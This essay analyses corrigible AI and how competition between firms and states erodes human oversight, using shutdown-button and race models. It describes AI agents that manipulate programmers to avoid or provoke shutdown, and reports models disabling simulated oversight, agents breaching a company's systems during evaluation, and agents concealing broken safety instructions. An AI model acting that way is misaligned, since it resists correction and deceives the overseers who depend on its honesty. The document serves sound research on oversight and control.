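# Competitive pressure and the loss of human oversight over corrigible AI

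## What corrigible AI promises and what a race does to its overseers

In AI safety research, a corrigible AI lets the people in charge of it correct it, retrain it or switch it off, and does not deceive or manipulate them to avoid this. Developers are unlikely to specify a powerful AI's goals perfectly on the first attempt, so they will want to fix mistakes as they find them, and a sufficiently capable AI could stop them. Corrigibility removes that obstacle, but people still have to look for the mistakes, and competition often gives them reasons to look less.

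Two rival firms might each use a corrigible AI to handle insurance claims, with staff who read its decisions before they take effect and can stop the system at any moment. The staff cost money and, probably worse, slow the work. A claim that the AI could settle in a minute waits overnight for approval, and most reviews change nothing. If one firm lets its AI settle claims alone, it can give customers an immediate answer and charge them less, and the other firm starts to lose business. Both firms can still switch off their AI, but nobody at the faster firm is reading the decisions that might give a reason to do so, and the slower firm now has a motive to stop reviewing decisions too.

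An AI's overseer is the person, firm or state whose corrections it accepts. Oversight means actually watching the AI, judging what it does and correcting it, not just being able to. The insurer delegates when it lets the AI act without a human approving each step. The two insurers are in a race, a contest in which each side gains by moving faster than the others and so has a reason to spend less on safety.

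### What the definition covers

The standard definition comes from Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*. It has four conditions:

1. The AI must at least tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It must not attempt to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It should tend to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, when they break, or at least notify the programmers of the breakage.
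4. It must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new systems. Any AI that it builds therefore has to be corrigible too.

An AI does not have these properties by default. An agent that maximises some measure of value (its utility function) will usually score higher on that measure if it keeps running and its measure is not changed. So it has a reason to resist shutdown and retraining, almost regardless of what the measure is.

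Soares and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a small model. The agent acts once, the programmers either press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. The agent gets the value of its normal task if they don't press the button, and a fixed reward for shutting down if they do. The agent can also manipulate the programmers, for example by misleading them, which reduces the value it gets from the task but makes a press less likely. If the shutdown reward is too low, the agent prefers to manipulate them. If the reward is too high, it prefers to provoke a press, possibly by doing harm on purpose.

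In an invented example, the task is worth 10 to the AI, the programmers press the shutdown button half the time, and manipulating them lowers the task's value by 1 but can cut the chance of a press to one in ten or raise it to nine in ten. With a shutdown reward of 5, honest conduct has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5, while making a press less likely has an expected value of 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 5 = 8.6. With a reward of 15, honest conduct has an expected value of 12.5, while making a press more likely has an expected value of 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 15 = 14.4. With a reward of 10, the same as the task, honest conduct has a higher expected value than either kind of manipulation.

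That balance fixes the toy case. For a full solution, Soares and colleagues (2015) wanted an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, has no incentive to prevent a press, has no incentive to cause one, builds only successors that also obey the button, and otherwise does its normal job. They knew of no design that met all five requirements. Nayebi (2026) still starts from the same five.

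The model also leaves out whatever affects the chance that the programmers press the button, other than the agent's own conduct. This gap matters a good deal once there are competitors. If the programmers are too busy to look, or would lose a contract by pressing, the chance falls towards zero, and the agent can satisfy every requirement without anyone ever correcting it.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, uses "corrigibility" in a broader sense, in which the AI also keeps its overseer informed, helps them work out whether they built the right AI, and leaves them in effective control of their resources. Such an AI turns off on request because that is one of the many things its overseer wants from it. Max Harms proposes making corrigibility the AI's only goal. Any other goal, even a good one, would give the AI a motive to resist whoever interrupts its pursuit of that goal, and Harms's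 proposal removes that motive.

Seth Herd expects developers to aim for something simpler than corrigibility, an AI that follows instructions. Such an AI might resist a new instruction if it is intent on finishing the last one, so Herd suggests ranking future instructions above the current task. He also worries about a world with many owners of such AIs, but that worry is about the owners. Christiano's version of corrigibility would help the two insurers most, because it includes telling overseers things they did not think to ask about.

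### Four conditions for human control

For people to control an AI in practice, and not just on paper, four things have to hold:

- the AI accepts correction;
- the overseer notices that it needs correcting;
- the overseer finds the correction worth its cost;
- correction by that one overseer is enough to deal with the problem.

A corrigible AI accepts human oversight by definition, but existing systems are not reliably corrigible. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by international experts, reported that models had disabled simulated oversight mechanisms in laboratory tests but did not show such abilities consistently in deployment. That summer, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The UN Scientific Panel on AI, in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in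 2026* (2026), concluded that halting the incident gives no assurance that humans can reliably keep agents under control. It also warned that current training methods can lead agents to knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they did, which a corrigible AI would avoid. Assuming that an AI will accept oversight is therefore generous, but the assumption is useful because it shows how much trouble would remain if the technical problem were solved.

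A corrigible AI helps people notice problems because it does not hide its errors and will report a broken safeguard. But it can still be wrong without knowing it, and then a person has to catch the error. People are not especially good at this. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* collects evidence of it in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis. The skill of checking may also fade. In one clinical study, doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI had fallen by about 6% three months after AI support was introduced. This is a single study over a short period, but the result is worrying because a reviewer who has lost the skill cannot simply resume the work when asked.

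In another experiment in the same report, 2,784 participants worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions, some of them wrong. Participants were less likely to correct the errors when doing so took extra effort or when they held a favourable view of AI. They were free to overrule the AI, but a little extra work put some of them off. Annotation is very different from running an insurer, and the strength of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the person is. Firms can change how accountable their reviewers are, so the result need not carry over to a company that takes review seriously, though serious review costs more.

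Corrigibility makes correction easier because the AI will not fight back, so nobody has to plan for a struggle. But correction still has ordinary commercial costs. A developer that delays a release for further testing risks losing market share to a less cautious one, and a firm that restricts what its AI can access gets less work out of it. Much of the harm from a bad decision may fall on outsiders. An insurer, for example, bears the whole cost of stopping its AI but may receive only part of the benefit, so it can be in the insurer's interest to leave an error alone that everyone else would want fixed.

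One overseer's correction may not be enough. If the cautious insurer withdraws its AI, its customers may move to the rival, whose AI would make the same kind of decision. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) gives a different kind of example, in which courts are flooded with AI-generated fake evidence and research journals with fake submissions. Humans can lose control in this way without any AI gaining it. Each system might obey its own user perfectly, but the journal's editor is not that user and can't switch the system off.

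The few models that underpin applications in many sectors are a partial exception, because a developer that corrects one of them can, in principle, correct many applications at once. But users have built their operations around the model, and changing it disrupts all of them, so the problem of cost returns on a larger scale.

### Active and passive loss of control

Researchers call a loss of control active when control fails because the AI undermines it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concentrates on severe cases, in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. For this to happen, a system would need to be able to evade oversight, tend to use that ability, and be deployed where it has the opportunity. Loss of control is passive when people adopt AI broadly and rely on it too much, leaving decisions or other important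 functions of society to it.

The 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* mentions passive loss of control only in a footnote to its chapter on loss of control. The 2025 edition explains it more fully. The AI's decisions may be too opaque, complex or fast for people to oversee meaningfully, or for anyone to have an incentive to try. Or people may stop checking because they trust the system and nobody requires them to check. Competition can lead companies and governments to delegate more than they would otherwise choose, for instance to stay ahead of a rival. By October 2026, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) had included competitive pressure in its description of passive loss of control, alongside strong trust in the AI's decisions.

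A corrigible AI would not take control by resisting its overseers, but it could still end up making nearly all the decisions. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a scenario in which AI systems start with emails and administrative work, go on to supervise departments, and end up managing supply chains that no human could handle. Nobody sets out to give up authority, but companies replace human managers because holding back would put them at an immediate economic disadvantage. In the same scenario, a state that removed AI from its military would endanger its own security.

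This scenario is a prediction with no measurements behind it. Some researchers expect that declining individual skills could add up to a wider failure of oversight in critical sectors, but the 2026 report's experts call such possibilities highly speculative and know of no good way to measure them. There is also a case for worrying more about the active kind. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence* concentrates on it because a system that resists correction is much harder to recover from. A corrigible AI can still be switched off, and some writers conclude that corrigibility would prevent gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence as AI replaces people in the economy, the state and culture. That conclusion holds only if the conditions about cost and other overseers are also met, and a competitor can cause both to fail.

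### Two games between overseers

Game theory can show exactly what a competitor changes. Suppose each insurer chooses whether to keep or drop oversight without knowing the other's choice. The illustrative numbers below represent how well each firm does by its own standards. They include harm to outsiders only to the extent that it also hurts the firm.

| What the firms do | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
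|---|---|---|
| Both keep oversight | 3 each | 4 each |
| One drops it, the other keeps it | 4 for the firm that drops it, 1 for the other | 3 for the firm that drops it, 1 for the other |
| Both drop it | 2 each | 2 each |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a firm does better by dropping oversight whether it expects its rival to keep it (4 against 3) or drop it (2 against 1). Both firms therefore drop oversight and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by keeping it. Economists call this a collective action problem, in which each party's best choice for itself leaves all of them worse off than a joint choice would. The outcome is also an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by changing its choice alone, since a firm that restored oversight while its rival did not would fall from 2 to 1.

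The assurance game looks similar, but each firm's best reply is to do what its rival does. If the rival keeps oversight, keeping it is better (4 against 3), perhaps because customers avoid an insurer whose AI nobody checks when they can choose one whose AI is checked. If the rival drops oversight, dropping it is better (2 against 1). The game therefore has two equilibria, one in which both firms keep oversight and one in which both drop it. Both firms prefer the first, but they can get stuck in the second simply because each doubts that the other will keep oversight.

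Let *p* be one firm's estimate of the chance that its rival keeps oversight. In the assurance game, keeping oversight is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, and dropping it is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. The firm therefore does better to keep oversight only if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to keep it (*p* > 1/2). In the prisoner's dilemma, keeping oversight is worth 1 + 2*p* and dropping it is worth 2 + 2*p*, so dropping it is better by 1 whatever the firm believes about its rival.

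This is why the remedy depends on the game. If one insurer lets inspectors in and proves that its reviewers are still at work, its rival in the assurance game does best by keeping its own. In the prisoner's dilemma, the rival learns that it can get 4 instead of 3 by dropping its reviewers, so the payoffs have to change. A fine of more than 1 for dropping oversight would be enough if every offender paid it. If inspectors catch only half of them, the fine has to exceed 2.

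Repeated interaction between firms can partly replace a fine. Suppose each firm keeps oversight until the other drops it, and then drops its own for good. A firm that drops oversight first earns 4 in that period and 2 in every later one, whereas it would earn 3 in every period if both kept oversight. It will therefore keep oversight if it values each period at least half as much as the one before. This works only if the firms can see what the other is doing, and it fails if one round can decide the race.

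It is hard to tell which game real competitors are playing, because the evidence most often offered, that caution puts a firm at a disadvantage when it acts alone, fits both. In each game, the lone cautious firm gets 1. The games differ in what happens to a firm that drops oversight while its rival keeps it. If customers, insurers or courts punish that firm, the game may be one of assurance. If the harm falls on third parties and liability is unclear, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes for many harms from AI, the prisoner's dilemma is the more natural fit.

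The same report suggests that the trade-off between safety and capability may be sharper for a country that perceives that others are not adopting comparable measures. That sounds like an assurance game, but a government in a prisoner's dilemma would have every reason to describe its position the same way. Voluntary promises do not settle which game is being played, because although several leading developers have adopted common safety measures, there is limited evidence on how well these work in the long run, when the two games would diverge.

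A sufficient penalty makes oversight the better choice in both games, while reassurance helps in only one. A policymaker who cannot tell which game the firms are in therefore has some reason to prefer the penalty. A penalty requires an authority that can inspect and punish both sides. Two insurers in the same country already answer to such an authority, but rival states do not, so they would have to rely far more on reassurance, even though it may not help in the game they are in.

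## How to estimate the safety a race gives up

The two insurers could only keep oversight or drop it. Real developers can also run fewer tests, shorten a review or give an AI slightly more freedom, so we need to estimate how much safety they will give up. Researchers do this with race models. In the simplest kind, each competitor chooses its level of safety once, without seeing the others' choices. The modeller has to decide who is competing, how much better it is to win than to lose, how much a given amount of safety slows a competitor down, and who suffers in a disaster. The modeller also has to decide whose AI can cause the disaster, because changing this assumption can reverse the conclusion.

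### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ, with every value equally likely. Each team chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. Only the winner's AI affects the outcome. It succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

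Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. When *e* is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster.

In a race between two teams with μ = 1 and *e* = 1, neither knows its own capability or its rival's. If both choose complete safety, each wins half the time and has an expected value of 0.5. If one team then lowers its safety to 0.9, it wins about 60% of the time, and nine in ten of its wins are safe, so its expected value rises to about 0.54. The rival has the same incentive, so both keep cutting until they reach a safety level of 0.5. Dropping to 0.4 would again raise a team's chance of winning to about 60%, but its expected value would fall from 0.25 to 0.24. The race therefore ends in disaster half the time, and each team's expected value is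 half what it would have been if both had stayed completely safe.

The general formula comes from comparing the gain and the loss from a small cut in safety, ε. The cut raises the team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But if the team would have won anyway, which happens one time in *n* when there are *n* teams, the cut just makes its AI more dangerous. The gain and the loss balance when *se*/μ = 1/*n*, so the equilibrium safety level is

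*s* = μ/(*en*), or 1 if that figure is above 1.

Halving the enmity in the example restores complete safety. Doubling μ does too, because differences in capability then matter more and a team gains less by skimping on precautions.

The same comparison gives a rough test for a real decision. If rivals start out equally safe, a small cut in safety benefits a developer when the relative rise in its chance of winning, multiplied by *e*, exceeds the relative fall in the chance of a safe outcome. Suppose that skipping a round of tests would raise a developer's chance of winning from 50% to 55%, a relative rise of 10%, and lower its chance of a safe outcome from 95% to 90%, a relative fall of about 5.3%. The developer gains by skipping the tests if *e* is 1 and narrowly loses if *e* is 0.5. *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible* also compares relative changes, and traces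 the bleak results of a very simple race model to unrealistic assumptions. Nobody knows these percentages for a frontier developer, so the test is mostly useful for identifying what to ask.

### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster:

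| Teams | μ | *e* | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

The race is always safest when teams know nothing about capabilities, including their own, because a team that knows it is weak also knows that it can win only by skimping on safety. When all capabilities are public, the leader's safety depends on the size of its lead, so a narrow lead is very dangerous. Suppose *e* is 1 and the leader is ahead by 0.3. If it chose a safety level of 0.5, the runner-up could win by choosing just under 0.2, and would prefer that to losing. So the leader cuts its own safety to 0.3, and the runner-up could then catch up only by abandoning safety altogether.

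This result depends heavily on the rule that the highest score always wins, however small the margin. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) varies how decisive a small lead is and finds that more decisive races are usually more dangerous. In its model, states that learn about their rivals may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut corners on safety. If a small lead often fails to win, states gain less by cutting corners, and the case for keeping rivals uninformed about each other is weaker. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy also makes trust, and therefore agreement, harder to build.

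### Whether more competitors make a race more dangerous

In the table, going from two teams to five raises the risk. Armstrong and colleagues found that adding teams always raises the risk when capabilities are unknown or public. When each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can lower the risk. With μ = 10 and *e* = 1, the chance of disaster is 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

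Polborn (2025) derives the reversal more generally in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*. Each competitor in his model chooses how much freedom to give its technology, which for AI means how much it may do independently. A catastrophe hits everyone if any competitor exceeds some unknown level of freedom. More freedom also improves a competitor's chance of winning, and a parameter, α, sets how much it helps. A firm that gives its AI 10% more freedom than its only rival wins 57% of the time if α is 3, and 95% of the time if α is 30.

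A firm that is more cautious than the boldest one lowers its own chance of winning without making anyone safer. It therefore loosens its restrictions to match the boldest firm's, and the competitor that most wants to win sets the level for all of them. In Polborn's worked example, the risk rises in proportion to the AI's freedom, and the benefit of winning is a tenth of the harm from a catastrophe. When α is 3, his formula puts the chance of catastrophe in the safest equilibrium at 6.7% with two firms and 4.5% with five. When α is 30, the chances are 42% and 32%. There is also always a worse equilibrium, in which every firm drops all restrictions because the others have.

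The two models differ on how the number of competitors affects safety because they make different assumptions about who can cause a disaster. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a team that cuts safety endangers the world only if it wins. With many competitors it seldom wins, so the cut adds little to the danger it faces. In Polborn's model, a firm that gives its AI more freedom endangers itself and everyone else whether or not it wins. More rivals don't reduce that danger, but they make it less likely that a little more freedom will decide the contest, so the firm has less to gain from it. A regulator considering a merger between AI developers would want to know whether only the leading system can do serious damage or any of them can.

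Polborn later co-wrote a paper with the opposite result. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. Speed improves its chance of arriving first, while safety makes AGI less likely to be catastrophic but delays it. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they spend more of it on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. The number of competitors is therefore a poor guide to risk unless one also knows what they can spend their money on and whose product can cause harm.

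### Racing at an expected loss

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical market size above which firms' expected payoff from achieving AGI turns from positive to negative, yet they still race. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a firm would suffer in a catastrophe whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well try to win.

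An example with invented numbers shows how this can be rational. Suppose that a safe AGI is worth 10 to the firm that builds it, a catastrophe is worth −20 to every firm, and the chance of catastrophe is 40%. Even a firm certain to win would expect 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 from building AGI. But a firm that stays out while its rival builds expects 0.4 × −20 = −8. If it joins and has an even chance of winning, it expects 0.6 × 5 − 8 = −5, so it does better by joining. This holds even if joining raises the chance of catastrophe, up to 52%. Both firms would get 0 if neither built AGI, so both would prefer a rule that stopped them both. For this reason, Bueno de Mesquita suggests that developers who call for regulation may be acting out of self-interest.

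The critical size also determines whether a government makes AGI safer by limiting resources such as computing power. More resources per firm always make AGI arrive sooner. They also make it safer if the market is below the critical size, because firms put some of the extra resources into safety, but more dangerous if the market is above it. A cap on computing power could therefore make AGI more dangerous in a market with few firms, since they would have less to spend on precautions. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then giving the remaining firms enough support to pursue both safety and new capabilities.

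The model also implies that if a firm can credibly commit to a slower, safer approach, its competitors should slow down too. A cautious public project can have a similar effect. These results give the direction of the effects but not their magnitude, and a regulator would still have to work out whether the actual market is above or below the critical size. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to estimate how strong the forces behind racing are.

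### When the size of the disaster matters

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) find in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research institute RAND, that a terrible enough risk can stop a race. In their model, two countries each choose a baseline or an accelerated approach to AGI. The first to get there receives *A* and the other *B*. If either accelerates, both lose *c*. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates gets there first with probability *x*, which is less than a half. Accelerating alone therefore brings an expected gain of (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), before subtracting *c*.

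If *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.25, that gain is 20. The countries' choices then depend on whether the shared cost is above or below 20:

| What the countries do | Cost of 10 | Cost of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 60 each | 60 each |
| One accelerates alone | 70 for that country, 30 for the other | 50 for that country, 10 for the other |
| Both accelerate | 50 each | 30 each |

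This is a prisoner's dilemma at a cost of 10 and an assurance game (Abraham and colleagues call it a coordination game) at a cost of 30. At the higher cost, mutual restraint is stable, but only if each country is more than two-thirds sure that the other will hold back.

A 2026 LessWrong post, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, calculates a similar boundary using the chance that AI destroys humanity. A 10% chance is enough to make a mutual pause stable if that outcome is nine times as bad as winning is good, and a 1% chance is enough if it is ninety-nine times as bad. The calculation assigns staying put a value of 0, and a player's estimate of the risk may be too low for the condition to hold, but the argument shows that a high-stakes race need not be a prisoner's dilemma.

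Tan (2026) comes to a much darker conclusion in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. In its model, two sides are close to deploying AGI, and the first to do so takes the whole prize. Suppose that deployment costs 10, the AI has an 80% chance of being safe, and each side would lose 100 in a disaster. If a safe AI is worth *V* to the leader, the leader expects 0.8*V* − 20 − 10. The follower wins nothing and faces the same risk of disaster, so it expects −20. The expected loss from disaster is the same for both and cancels out, so leading is better than following whenever *V* exceeds 12.5.

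Deployment has a positive expected value for the leader only if *V* exceeds 37.5. Tan calls the range from 12.5 to 37.5 the suicide region. In this range, each side deploys at an expected loss because it would lose more by coming second. If the harm from a disaster were 1,000 instead of 100, the upper limit would rise to 262.5 but the lower limit would stay at 12.5, so the region would grow without either side being deterred. (Tan's proof subtracts the two limits in the wrong order, but the gap does widen.) A planner who cared about both sides would count the harm twice and, with the original harm of 100, wait until *V* reached 62.5.

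Beliefs about rivals can make matters worse. Suppose a side thinks its own AI is 80% likely to be safe and its rival's only 70%. Following now has an expected value of −30, the same as leading with an AI of no value. The side would deploy for any positive *V* and would consider this responsible. Tan calls the extra incentive a saviour premium. It grows with the size of the disaster, so the people most worried about AI may be in the greatest hurry to build it first.

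In the RAND game, two countries that both hold back avoid the shared cost, so a bigger cost gives them more reason for restraint. But in Tan's model, a side that holds back just lets its rival deploy an equally dangerous AI. Tan treats the RAND game as describing choices before a race starts, and his own model as describing a race already under way. That seems fair, but the pressure to deploy can still ease during a race. If monitoring shows that the rival is a long way from being able to deploy, Tan accepts that the leader can go back to weighing the expected costs and benefits, though the danger returns when the rival gets close.

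Tan's remedies work by removing the symmetry. In the example, a penalty of 200 that falls only on a leader whose AI proves unsafe would raise the point of deployment from 12.5 to 62.5, the point the planner would choose. Giving the loser 40% of the prize would have the same effect. The penalty has to be twice one side's loss from the disaster, and no company could pay that much after a real catastrophe. Tan therefore proposes that developers post money in advance and forfeit it if they deploy without independent safety certification. Even a deposit smaller than the full penalty would delay deployment somewhat.

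### Which results apply to corrigible AI

Most of these researchers had misaligned AI in mind, and a corrigible AI would remove much of that danger. But the mathematics requires only some harm that becomes more likely as competitors cut corners. The shared cost in the RAND game already includes instability between great powers and misuse by people who want to make weapons of mass destruction. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of races between states, also concerns crisis escalation and uncontrolled proliferation. An engineered pandemic or a nuclear war could hurt winners and losers alike, even if every AI obeyed its overseer. With harms like these, competitors could still race at an expected loss, and Tan's suicide region could still exist. Corrigibility would change the size of the numbers in these models, which in the RAND game may change which game the countries are playing.

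Other harms fall unevenly, so Tan's cancellation doesn't apply to them. Suppose the leader's AI makes errors that cause a loss of 40 for the leader and 100 for its rival. With the other numbers unchanged, leading is worth 0.8*V* − 18 and following is worth −20, so the leader deploys even if *V* is 0. If the leader instead loses 100 and the rival 40, the leader deploys only if *V* exceeds 27.5. An insurer whose automated decisions mostly hurt its customers is closer to the first case, in which the leader deploys recklessly, unless the law makes it compensate them.

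A corrigible AI also obeys an overseer who wants to use it against rivals. *Racing to the Precipice* counts such an AI as a success and represents the harm to the losing teams as enmity. Making AI corrigible would not reduce that harm. Armstrong and colleagues recommend reducing enmity through trust, shared discoveries and joint projects, which applies whether or not the AI has a technical problem.

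Polborn's model translates most directly, because its firms choose how much to delegate. Its catastrophe can also be social, such as AI quickly replacing most traditional jobs. Firms would face pressure to match the boldest firm even if the AI were corrigible. But Polborn's finding that two competitors are the worst case requires a disaster that a single firm can trigger and that hits every firm in full. People might instead lose control gradually, with each firm adding to the problem by delegating a little more. If a firm gains 3 by dropping human review and causes a total harm of 8, spread equally over all firms including itself, it bears 4 when there are two firms and keeps the review, but bears only 2 when there are four and drops the review. Extra competitors therefore increase this kind of harm, as they do with ordinary pollution.

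The ability to switch an AI off does not remove the incentive to deploy it too early. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, model two firms that can each deploy an AI now or test it first and deploy later. If an AI deployed now turns out to be unsafe, the firm can withdraw it to prevent further harm, but pays for only part of the harm already done. A firm that deploys first gains a larger share of the market. Both firms may deploy early to avoid losing market share, even if testing alone would reveal everything about safety.

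This rush is more likely when the firms use similar technology. Similar systems tend to be safe or unsafe together, and a head start is most valuable if the rival's AI will also prove safe and would otherwise take half the market. But Choi and colleagues also find that competition can make firms too slow. When testing is imprecise, a firm may wait for its rival to deploy and learn from the result. As the chance of an unsafe AI rises, the firms first rush, then wait for each other, and finally neither deploys early, which is also what they would choose jointly. Real developers may therefore hold back for selfish reasons, and an observer could easily mistake this for caution.

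### Whether AI development has to be a race

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that it is not in major powers' own interests to race to AGI. Racing, they say, would greatly increase catastrophic risks, including nuclear instability, and make safety research less likely to succeed. They also doubt that the winner would completely dominate the losers, and they think cooperation, perhaps with carefully designed deterrence, is a workable alternative. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would encourage secrecy, which makes public debate about the risks harder.

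The outcome of the RAND game depends heavily on whether the winner would dominate. With a shared cost of 10, the two countries were in a prisoner's dilemma because accelerating alone gained them 20. If second place is worth 70 instead of 20, accelerating alone gains only 7.5, which is less than the shared cost, so mutual restraint becomes stable. Tan's result also depends on the value of second place, which he assumes is almost nothing. If the runner-up would get similar AI a few months later and do well from it, the race will probably be less desperate than either model predicts.

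But a country that accepts all of this may still race if it expects its rival to, so the argument works only if both sides are persuaded and each knows that the other is. For the same reason, talk of a race can help to start one, as Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh warned in 2018. When the shared loss is 30, a country whose advisers keep insisting that the rival is racing may become less than two-thirds sure that the rival will hold back, and accelerate, even if the rival would have preferred not to race.

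Developers might also hold back because caution benefits them. Abraham and colleagues mention that accelerated development could cause small accidents and a public backlash, which would slow the leader down, and that a follower may benefit from the leader's work. They also extend their game to a series of rounds, in which countries earn something from ordinary AI until AGI arrives. This allows a rough calculation of how much more a careful country would have to earn for restraint to be stable. In the prisoner's dilemma with a cost of 10, suppose that each country settles on one approach for good. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, mutual restraint is stable as long as a careful country earns at least 1.1 more per round than it would by accelerating alone. If the chance is 50%, it has to earn at least 10 more per round.

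Customers who prefer well-tested AI could plausibly provide the smaller premium, although the game cannot show that they do. The larger premium is harder to imagine, since it equals a tenth of the value of winning the whole race. Demand for safety is therefore likely to restrain developers most while AGI still seems far off, and much less once they believe the next round could decide the race.

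## How to tell whether corrigibility slows or speeds the race

A developer that can correct its AI or switch it off has less to fear from deploying it, and so may deploy it sooner or supervise it less. Corrigibility could then make each deployment safer while speeding up the race, and the overall risk could rise or fall.

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, considered how one person, or one institution acting as a unit, delegates work to one AI system. The person has to understand the system, instruct it, and keep control when understanding and instructions fail, for instance by shutting it down. Corrigibility mostly concerns control. Critch and Krueger gave an early warning that solving all three problems might make competing institutions more willing to deploy AI that was close to transforming the world in ways nobody could stop.

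They also expected any success to spread quickly. Other people would want a share in the system, its makers would want to sell copies, and rivals would want to build their own. Once there was a method for controlling one AI, many people would soon be controlling many AIs, whose interactions nobody had studied. In the stock market's "flash crash" of May 2010, competing firms' trading algorithms interacted in this way. Research on controlling one AI helps later research on controlling many, and the harm comes when developers deploy before that later research is done.

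Critch and Krueger offered this as something to avoid, not as a forecast. They also gave grounds for optimism, such as the Montreal Protocol, which governments agreed to only 14 years after scientists discovered that CFCs damage the ozone layer. Critch was less tentative in a 2024 essay, *Safety isn't safety without a social model*, where he claimed that advances in alignment almost always bring powerful AI closer, because companies immediately use them to ship products and build internal tools faster. One commenter replied that if AI with badly specified goals is a much bigger danger than AI that obeys the wrong people, more obedient AI could still be worth having even if it speeds up development. Both could be right, so the answer depends on how large each effect is.

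The worst case may be an AI that is only fairly safe. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, describe a "dangerous valley" in which an AI is safe enough for its developer to want to deploy it but not safe enough for society to benefit. Suppose that deployment earns the developer 10 and benefits nobody else, while a failure costs the developer 20 and everyone else 180. The developer will deploy if the chance of failure is below 50%, but society gains only if it is below 5%. Cutting the chance of failure from 60% to 20% would therefore leave society worse off by an expected 30, because the developer would deploy an AI it would otherwise have held back. Krueger makes the same argument in a talk, *Sociotechnical AI safety*, and calls the valley a "ditch of danger".

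### Risk compensation

Risk compensation means taking more risk in response to a safety measure. An insurer does this if it dismisses some of its reviewers because its AI has become easier to correct. In moral hazard, by contrast, people take more risk because somebody else will bear the harm, as the insurer might if it bought cover against its AI's mistakes.

People do not always respond to a safety measure by taking more risks, a tendency called risk compensation. A 2000 review by Hedlund, cited in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024), found that it depends on how visible the measure is, how effective people think it is, whether they have a motive to change their behaviour, and how much control they have over the situation. A developer of corrigible AI seems to meet all four conditions, since it knows about the safeguard, trusts it, gains from moving faster and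 decides when to deploy. But nearly all the research on risk compensation concerns personal injury and health, and companies may not behave as individuals do.

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe examine how risk compensation could affect a race between two states. In each round, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version of a technology that it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The powerful version offers a better chance of winning but a greater risk of a disaster that hurts both states. States may learn more between rounds, and a state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy without risk.

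In one example, losing the race is 30% as bad as a disaster, one state is ahead, and a weaker version that a state understands well carries a 5% risk of disaster. If the most powerful version carries a risk above about 20%, there is an equilibrium in which both states wait and deploy the weaker version only if the follower catches up. If the risk is below about 17%, the only equilibrium is for both to deploy the most powerful version they can at every stage.

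Under the model's rules, cutting the risk of the most powerful version from 21% to 16% raises the overall chance of disaster from about 4% to about 17%. Cutting that version's risk further, almost to the example's minimum of 5%, would still leave the overall chance above 5%. These figures assume that the states always settle on the safest equilibrium available.

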